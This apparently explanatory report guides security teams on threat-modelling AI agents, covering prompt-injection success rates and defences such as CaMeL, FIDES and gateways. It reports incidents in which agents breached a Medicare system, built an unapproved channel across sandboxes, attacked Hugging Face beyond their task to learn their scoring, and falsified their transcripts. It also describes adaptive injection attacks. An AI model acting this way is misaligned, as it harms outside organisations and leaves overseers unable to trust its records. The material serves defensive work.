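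OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing its past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it notified the agency that runs Medicare by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

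The second incident, in July, was much larger. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents in separate sandboxes, which should have kept them from communicating. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed each other through an internal service they shared, and set up a message board that nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others.

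About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test scored them. Agents joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

Some also falsified their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the scoring system would check them. The investigators found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

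These figures are approximate. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also covered only part of what happened. Redwood Research notes that agents had already used message boards like this one during training, from May onwards, and that the break-in at OpenAI's own systems went on after 13 July.

Neither case involved an ordinary business deployment. In the July incident, an unusually persistent internal model produced most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 5%. The incidents therefore show which kinds of harm belong in a threat model, but not how often a company's own agent would behave this way.

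### What a list of external attackers would miss

A threat model that lists only external attackers covers only paths that start with something an attacker can influence. The Medicare breach started with a legitimate research request, so OpenAI could have blocked every malicious document and still not prevented it.

The list of assets would also have been too short, because companies normally list the systems and data they own, and in both incidents the agents harmed someone else. Any agent that can reach the internet can damage organisations missing from its owner's diagram, and the owner may be held responsible. Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for AI developers who don't take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by their models.

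A standard diagram would have shown no data flow between the sandboxes in the July test, but the agents created one through a service they all had a legitimate reason to use. For every service that several agents share, including file stores, caches and ticket systems and not only messaging tools, the team should check whether one agent can leave something there that another can read.

The falsified transcripts show that an agent's record of its work may not be good evidence of what it did. So the company should keep the main audit log where the agent can't write to it, and compare it with the logs of the systems the agent used.

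Task-scoped credentials would not have prevented the Medicare breach, and there was no credential to revoke, because the agent got in without an account. Delegation limits what an agent can do with the access a company gives it. To prevent attacks on systems the agent has no access to, the company needs to limit where the agent can connect, and to detect attempts, it needs to monitor outgoing traffic.

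The threat models of the organisations under attack would probably cover someone breaking in from outside, but might not cover an intruder with no criminal purpose, or one that turns to a statistics portal because it couldn't reach another agency's data. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government had good processes for malicious activity. However, those processes were not designed for a novel incident of this kind, and uncertainty about how new it was delayed discussion of its wider implications. The review advises agencies to consider how autonomous threats may change which systems come under attack.

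### Insider or faulty software

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, according to The Next Web. He also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

The comparison helps because security teams already plan for insiders who might misuse legitimate access. They limit what one person can do alone, require a second person for large payments, and keep people away from the logs of their own activity. Each of these precautions would also make sense for the agents in the July incident.

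The opposing view is that an agent is software, and that calling it an insider treats it too much like a person. The July presentation to the IETF group warned that agents are "sometimes wrongly treated as humans". There are practical reasons to agree. A company can test an agent thousands of times before deployment, return to an earlier version and switch it off without notice. Disciplinary action and prosecution deter human insiders but have no comparable effect on an agent. An insider programme that looks for grievances or money troubles would find none in an agent. Calling an agent an insider may also suggest that it is to blame, whereas OpenAI says that whoever deployed it remains responsible.

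In the July incident, hundreds of agents worked together at the speed of software. They divided the work, changed their approach when something failed and interfered with the evidence. Calling this a software fault would leave out much of what a defender needs to know, because an ordinary fault tends to produce the same error under the same conditions, and a programmer can find the line that caused it. Comparing the agents to a single insider would also leave out their number and speed.

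OpenAI's comparison suggests using both views. It gives employees an approval policy based on their role, conventional software a set of fixed rules, and an agent authority for one task, with independent approval for anything beyond it. The insider view is better for working out what an agent might do with its access, including things nobody asked for, while the software view is better for issuing credentials, testing updates and deciding who is responsible. A company that gives its agent an employee account because it thinks of the agent as a colleague wrongly applies the insider view to credentials, and won't be able to distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's in its logs.

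## How often injected instructions succeed

Developers report how often injected instructions succeed as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack makes the agent do what the attacker wants. Most of these figures appear in system cards, the documents that developers release with a new model to report its tests.

### What the rate depends on

The success rate of injected instructions can vary widely for the same model, depending on where it operates. VentureBeat compared results from the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the agent operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

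How often injected instructions succeed depends on the surface (coding, browser, desktop or connected tools), the number of attempts, the safeguards and the attacker. A fixed attacker replays a set of known attacks, while an adaptive one changes the attack after seeing how the agent responds. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) warns that fixed sets of attacks can give false reassurance, because a model may resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

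Success rates also depend on whether they count attempts or scenarios. In one browser test, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%. The scenario rate is more useful to a company whose attacker can try more than once.

Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, can raise or lower the success rate of injected instructions. With it on, injections against Opus 4.8 succeeded more often in the browser (31.5%, against 17.8% with it off) but less often in coding (7.03% against 17.44%).

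### The browser results

Anthropic ran its browser tests in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, with ten attempts per scenario. It tested each model without safeguards and then in auto mode, which scans incoming content for injected instructions and blocks actions that look dangerous. The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. In all the results below, the models used extended thinking.

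| Card | Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| July | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| September | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| September | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
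| September | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The zero for Opus 5 therefore reflects the model and auto mode together. Auto mode also cut the attack success rate from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5, and from 31.5% to 0.08%, a single successful attempt, for Opus 4.8. A company that uses the same model in its own harness, without those safeguards, should start from the figures in the third and fourth columns.

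The "no safeguards" condition doesn't exist in Cowork itself, which always scans incoming content. Anthropic switched the scanning off to measure the model alone.

Anthropic's July card describes the browser test as adaptive, but according to the September card, the attacks came from testing against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then applied them to the newer ones. The test therefore measures how well old attacks transfer to newer models, and an attacker working directly against Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

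### The same models against a stronger attacker

The coding results depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan, an AI security company, supplies Anthropic with an automated attacker called Shade, which makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. For the September card, Gray Swan also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on. "Probes" refers to scans of incoming content, without auto mode's check on actions.

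| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

With probes on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5. Anthropic describes this as a highly permissive test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was later scored on. The 90.93% success rate is therefore a poor forecast of how often ordinary attacks would succeed. But the rate rose from under 3% to over 90% without any change to Opus 5, so the lower figure reflects the earlier attacker's limits as much as the model's resistance.

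The Fable 5.1 row also includes responses from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's products pass a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter for cyberattack content flags it, and the tests have included this step since September. In the earlier attacker's test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 in that test and 2,826 in the stronger attacker's test.

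Those clean runs may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to injection, since the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like attacks. A company that deploys Fable 5.1 also deploys the fallback, so the combined rate is the relevant one. A filter meant to stop people from using the model for hacking can leave the agent more exposed to injection.

### How the developers compare

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that covers several companies' models. Its partners included AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Contestants in public competitions write attacks meant to steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or trigger a payment. Gray Swan keeps the attacks that work on several models and replays them, so they don't adapt to the model being tested.

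The version in the July card had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models were 30.4% and 43.9%.

By September the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The change for Opus 5 could come from the new attacks, the fallback or both. Its earlier 2.0% is not directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 1.0% because the two figures come from different versions of the test.

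Fable 5.1's average also combines surfaces with different rates. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% for desktop use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools.

Anthropic's lead is large. Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to injection, but tested other models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would favour the competitors. But Anthropic chose to report this benchmark after retiring an older one, and it publishes the results in its own cards.

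The other developers have published less. When VentureBeat compared cards in February, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included scores on injection benchmarks but didn't break them down by surface or show how the success rate grew with repeated attempts. Google claimed increased resistance in its Gemini 3 card but gave no absolute rates. Both companies have released newer models since, so a buyer should check the current cards. The figure for Meta's Muse Spark comes from Anthropic's card, and a buyer would have to ask Meta for results by surface.

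### What repeated attempts do

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* fail.

For Opus 5 on the July benchmark, *p* was 0.2% and *k* was 15, which gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The reported figure was 2.0%. The table applies the same formula to other published results.

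| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan, July | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, desktop, July | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

Rounding doesn't explain the first gap, since even a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. If attempts against Opus 4.6 were independent, the cumulative success rate would have exceeded 78.6% by the eighth try.

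The formula gives too high a figure because attacks succeed more often in some scenarios than in others. The Opus 5 desktop test shows this most clearly. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in total, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was roughly 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, which averages to 0.54%.

Something similar probably happened with Opus 4.6. The reported 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, which suggests that the injection never succeeded in three scenarios, even without safeguards.

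A security team can't rely much on the lower reported figures, because it doesn't know which kind of scenario its deployment resembles. If it resembles the weak one, at least one of 15 attempts, each with a 7.5% chance of success, would succeed about 69% of the time. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, since the formula assumes that *p* stays the same.

### What zero successes can show

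An attack success rate can be above zero even if no attack succeeds in a test. At 95% confidence, zero successes in Anthropic's 129 scenarios rules out only rates above roughly 2.3%. If attacks could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, the chance of drawing 129 and seeing none break would be 0.977^129, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of scenarios approximates the upper limit on the rate, which is about 2.7% for Fable 5.1's zero in 110.

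The desktop results show that ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent tests. Counting all 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 separately would therefore make the limit too low, at 0.23%.

The limit also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will face. Anthropic selected them, and an attacker will look for others. Anthropic's commissioned evaluation of Opus 5 in auto mode ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found no successes, so the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, then reported success rates of 60–80% in a small sample for a targeted attack on Anthropic's coding agent in the same mode. Both results can be correct, because the commissioned test measured an average over its scenarios and wunderwuzzi looked for an attack that worked.

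### Whether browser injection is nearly solved

The Decoder reported the July results under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the article states that the zero success rate holds only in auto mode. It also notes that OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Resistance to injected instructions has improved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a 1.4% success rate against its browser extension with improved safeguards. Anthropic called a rate of about 1% a "meaningful risk" and said no browser agent was immune. The newer tests use different attacks, so the figures don't form a single trend, but in the July test Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on the same scenarios.

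OpenAI's statement is about whether anyone can guarantee that no injection will work, which a test can't settle. The doubt arises because models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Willison (2025) quotes Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who argue that each proposed fix gives attackers something new to imitate. A low success rate doesn't refute this argument, because the model may have learned to recognise only the attacks tried so far.

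The coding results support OpenAI's caution. In February, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0%. By July, it was 7.03% against Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding test, and in September the stronger Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in most attempts. Because the models and tests differed, these results don't show that Claude became weaker, but they do show that an early 0% can be a poor predictor of later results. Neither the July nor the September card includes a browser test against an attacker trained like the stronger Shade.

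Anthropic's best counterargument is that real attackers have a harder job, because they usually don't know how the target is set up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is convincing for an internal agent that outsiders can't examine, but less so for a browser agent that anyone can install, since an attacker can practise on their own copy before approaching a company. Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1% per inbox, the attacker should expect one success.

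On this evidence, Anthropic has made known browser attacks much less likely to work in its own products. Calling the problem "nearly solved" goes too far, because results from 129 selected scenarios may not hold for every attack someone might write.

### Using the number in a threat model

The team should consider the attack success rate when estimating likelihood. It should still assume that an injection succeeds when working out the effective blast radius, because the rate does not affect what the agent could then do.

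Suppose a browser agent visits ten hostile pages a month, each with a new attack. The reported 0% success rate would predict no incidents, while the upper limit of 2.3% would predict nearly three a year (10 × 12 × 0.023). The company may accept that many if the worst result is a misleading summary that someone will check. If the agent can pay suppliers, three is far too many, and the team needs a limit on payments whichever figure it believes.

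The team should record each rate with the conditions that produced it:

- the model and any fallback model
- the harness, surface and safeguards
- whether the attacker was fixed or adaptive, and which model it trained on
- the number of attempts and scenarios, and which of the two the percentage counts
- the date of the test

If a vendor supplies only a benchmark score, VentureBeat suggests that buyers ask for results for each surface and over repeated attempts, and count a missing answer against the vendor. Buyers should also ask whether the safeguards used in the test are on by default in the product and plan they are buying.

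An attack success rate needs replacing when the model changes. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but did worse against the earlier coding attacker, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer for every use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its system card has a separate section on prompt injection. A company moving to Fable 5.2 should use the figures from that card instead of those for 5.1.

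## Limits enforced outside the model

Once an injection succeeds, the damage depends on the limits enforced outside the model. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The payment system should enforce the payment threshold, and the code repository should block unsafe changes. An instruction in the prompt may influence what the agent attempts, but it can't stop a request the agent has already sent.

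### A coding agent reads a hostile file

OpenAI's coding agent is fixing a bug in a private repository when it finds hostile instructions there. It is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for others to review. Suppose the model follows the instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

| What the agent attempts | Limit that stops it | What can still get through |
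|---|---|---|
| Download the package | The sandbox can reach only the company's own package store | A flaw in an approved package |
| Add the package to the project | The repository's dependency policy rejects it | Similar code that the agent writes itself |
| Disable the security test | The repository rejects changes to protected tests | A weakness that the test doesn't look for |
| Merge the change | The agent's task-scoped credential doesn't allow merging | A bad change that a human reviewer approves |
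| Send the source code elsewhere | Outbound network rules block the destination | Code sent to a permitted destination |

The first two limits are both needed. Many packages run code during installation, so a package that is checked only when someone merges the change may already have run on the agent's machine. The repository's rule is needed because a developer could add the same package from another machine. Logs of the blocked attempts can help the security team find the text that caused them.

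*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies a test from the 1970s to controls like these. To pass, a control must check every request, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. A repository rule fails this test if the agent can use its own credential to edit the rule.

### Rules at the affected resource

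A rule enforced at the resource checks the request itself, such as the amount, the recipient or the record. The result is the same whether the request came from hidden instructions, a model's mistake or a stolen token.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the advantage of checking a model's responses in ordinary code. An automated attacker made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model across nine set-ups, revising its approach after each response. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before delivery, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But a filter can detect a few planted secrets more easily than it can recognise any confidential sentence, so a company shouldn't expect the same result for its contracts.

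Limits enforced outside the model require someone to write and maintain rules in every system the agent can affect. Each rule covers only what its author thought to include. A spending limit would have let through the subscription renewal by OpenAI's invoice agent, but a rule requiring an existing purchase order would probably have stopped it.

### Sandboxes and outbound restrictions

A sandbox matters most when an agent can run shell commands, because a shell can do the work of many other tools. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. For example, a company might stop the agent's email tool from sending a file to outsiders, but a shell command could still upload that file to a website.

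Outbound restrictions can stop data from leaving even if nobody anticipated how the attacker would obtain it. The simplest version blocks all destinations except those on an approved list. However, an approved destination may pass data on, as a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak. Approved file-sharing sites are a particular problem because an attacker can have an account there too.

A task fails when it needs a website that isn't on the list, but the company can let the agent run routine commands inside the sandbox without asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. The team should test the configuration by trying to reach a forbidden file and a forbidden address from inside the sandbox.

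### Planning before reading: CaMeL

A different kind of limit keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
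2. The harness runs the program, which fetches the notes and stores them where the planning model can't read them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software running the program checks where the data came from and whether the company's policies allow the call.

Instructions hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but they can't add a step that emails it to a stranger, because the program is already written. They could still change the data an existing step uses, such as a recipient's address copied from the notes. The policy check in step 4 is meant to catch this, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains.

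Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as the undefended agent.

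The design is a poor fit for tasks where the agent must read something before deciding what to do, such as "deal with whatever this email asks for". The program can include branches for different situations, but an attacker may then influence which one runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts this approach to agents that operate a desktop. The planner writes the loops and branches in advance, and a second model interprets the screenshots.

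CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent got the applicants' details from the database agent and included a summary in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the hidden instruction and also sent the details to an outsider.

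To protect handovers between agents, multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data to the next agent separately, and the software blocks any instruction that includes text from a tool. In tests with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL did so at a handover between agents. The tests used fixed attacks, so an attack designed for the handover might succeed against ordinary CaMeL more than 0.2% of the time.

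These low attack rates came with a substantial loss of usefulness. On a separate benchmark of multi-agent work, CaMeL cut task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL cut it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### Labels that follow the data: FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model read untrusted text but restricts what the agent can do afterwards. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

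When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on every source. Trusted text mixed with untrusted text becomes untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The software then applies two main rules. A consequential action must come from a context with no untrusted text, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

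If untrusted text could not be hidden from the planner, one email from a stranger would block most further actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results where the planner cannot see them, much as CaMeL does. Suppose the user asks the agent to check for a meeting request and add it to the calendar. A second model without tools reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. The planner sees that one word, which cannot contain hidden instructions, so a policy can allow the planner to continue.

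Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. The injection counts below exclude cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Set-up | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
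| FIDES without label rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every attack in both set-ups that used them. Hiding text from the planner recovered some of the lost usefulness, but FIDES still completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. In over 40% of those tasks, the right steps depend on the content of the data. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, doubled the advantage of FIDES over an ordinary agent under the same rules from 8 to 16 percentage points.

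*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), argues that this comparison is unfair because a company wouldn't let an undefended agent take consequential actions without asking someone. They built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner is given the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%.

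Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole document. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. This saves time, but a user who misses a hidden eleventh instruction in the email approves it along with the rest.

All of these results depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a gap. CaMeL and FIDES also treat tool descriptions as trusted, so neither protects against a poisoned MCP server. Neither can prevent a misleading summary, because the harm is in the text and involves no forbidden action.

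### Gateways that check each tool call

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against rules. It is easier to add to an existing system than CaMeL or FIDES, which require a different kind of planner. OpenAI recommends combining a gateway with a register of approved tools, so that an agent can't use a tool just because it found it.

Progent is an open-source system that checks each call's tool name and arguments. Its developers reported that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, repeated the test on part of the benchmark with a small open model. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to fool Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though they caution that the attack may have been weak. Task completion under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed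 about fifteen times as many model calls.

Most of those extra calls came from Progent using a model to write and update its rules. This leaves part of the gateway open to deception, so rules written by people are safer where the task is predictable. Progent also doesn't track where an argument came from, so a call passes even if hidden text supplied the recipient and amount, as long as both are permitted.

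A gateway also needs a record of what each tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built one that uses a model to label MCP tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 new tools, its main label matched human judgement for 90%, but its full set of labels matched for only 69%. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A company with a few dozen tools can have people label them instead.

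### Detectors and reviewing models

OpenAI separates enforced controls from advisory checks. A policy that blocks a destination is enforced, while a detector that scans text for injected instructions is advisory, as is a second model that reviews proposed actions, like Chrome's critic. These advisory checks may block something automatically, but they can be wrong in ways an attacker can exploit.

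*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including detectors, special prompts and extra training. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap with a small open model. Average attack success against existing defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

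Detectors are still worth having. Many attackers reuse known methods, and in Anthropic's September tests, scanning greatly reduced even the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5. An alert can also lead investigators to the document that carried the instructions. Reviewing models can flag actions that no fixed rule covers, such as the invoice agent's renewal. But OpenAI says advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically, so a good detector score does not justify raising the payment limit.

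### Human approval

Companies often rely on a person to decide what the other limits can't. Meta's Rule of Two also requires human supervision when an agent has all three risky properties. OpenAI wants reviewers to see the action's effect, resource and destination, but they also need to know whether anyone can undo it. Many approval prompts show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

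That study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in one session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't explain the action well enough.

Clearer prompts are only a partial safeguard. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those seven actions. About a third let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and the same proportion let it read private messages.

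In a second group, a model screened the actions first and referred only the doubtful ones to the user. It correctly referred all seven, and the users approved 46% of them. A third group wrote their own rules in advance but set 114 of the 140 to "ask me". They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

This simulation had no real stakes, and some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, the result casts doubt on an assumption behind Prudentia's security results, that a person would stop any malicious action the system referred to them. It also fits Anthropic's study of paid developers, few of whom refused a dangerous command.

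*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that frequent approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so it isn't evidence that users trust the agent. A product that learns from these approvals could therefore turn a tired user's habit into a standing permission. The study also notes that agents look for another way to get the same result after a refusal. A refusal should therefore block the effect, such as deleting a folder, and not just one command that would cause it.

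Human approval works better when the system asks for it less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and asks a person only about the rest. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone.

A company should also check that its product asks for permission when it is supposed to. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

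Approval can't undo earlier sensitive reads, or recall a payment or email that someone wrongly approved. For these cases, the team needs a limit on what the agent can read, a cap on payment amounts, or a delay during which someone can cancel.

### When strict limits push staff elsewhere

The main practical objection to these limits is that employees will go around them. An agent that fails half of its banking tasks isn't much use, and an employee with a deadline may paste the same data into a personal account on an unapproved service, where the company has no limits or logs. OpenAI acknowledges this risk, and the users who turned off approval prompts show that people abandon controls that get in their way. None of these works measures how many employees switch to unapproved tools, so a company would have to check its own network traffic to find out.

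The objection is strongest against uniform limits. A company can give a lot of freedom to an agent that only reads public websites and reserve strict rules for payments, customer records and production systems. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit blocked a legitimate task and what evidence would justify an exception. An approved exception should expire so that one urgent job doesn't permanently widen the agent's access.

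Strict limits can also make an agent more convenient. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 and completed a similar share of the tasks. Staff may therefore accept a firm limit on where data can go more readily than a prompt before every message. If they still avoid the approved agent, the company should find out which tasks fail and fix those before loosening a limit for everyone.

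## What to settle before an agent gets access

A security team can combine the published guidance into one review with nine steps, done in order because each step uses the results of earlier ones. The table applies the review to OpenAI's invoice agent, which is allowed to pay approved invoices but might renew a lapsing contract on its own. OpenAI describes the agent only briefly, so the systems, people and amounts in the table are hypothetical.

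| Step | What it produces | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory and owner | A register entry with a named owner | Runs on a company server; the head of accounts payable owns it |
| 2. Authorised task | A statement of what the agent may and may not do | Pay approved invoices that match an open purchase order; never agree to, renew or change a contract |
| 3. Inputs | A list of the text that can influence the agent, and who can write it | Supplier emails and attached invoices |
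| 4. Reach | A list of data, tools and destinations | Purchase orders, supplier register, payment service, email to suppliers |
| 5. Paths | Each route from an input or a mistake to a consequential action | Five, listed below |
| 6. Boundaries | A limit outside the model on each path | Rules in the payment service and the mail gateway |
| 7. Tests | A record of what the agent attempted and what took effect | Hostile invoices, forbidden payment requests, a lapsing subscription |
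| 8. Monitoring and response | Alerts, a named responder and a rehearsed way to stop the agent | Daily check of payments; the on-call analyst can stop the agent |
| 9. Decision | Approval, conditional approval or refusal | Approved for 90 days, with conditions |

### Defining the task

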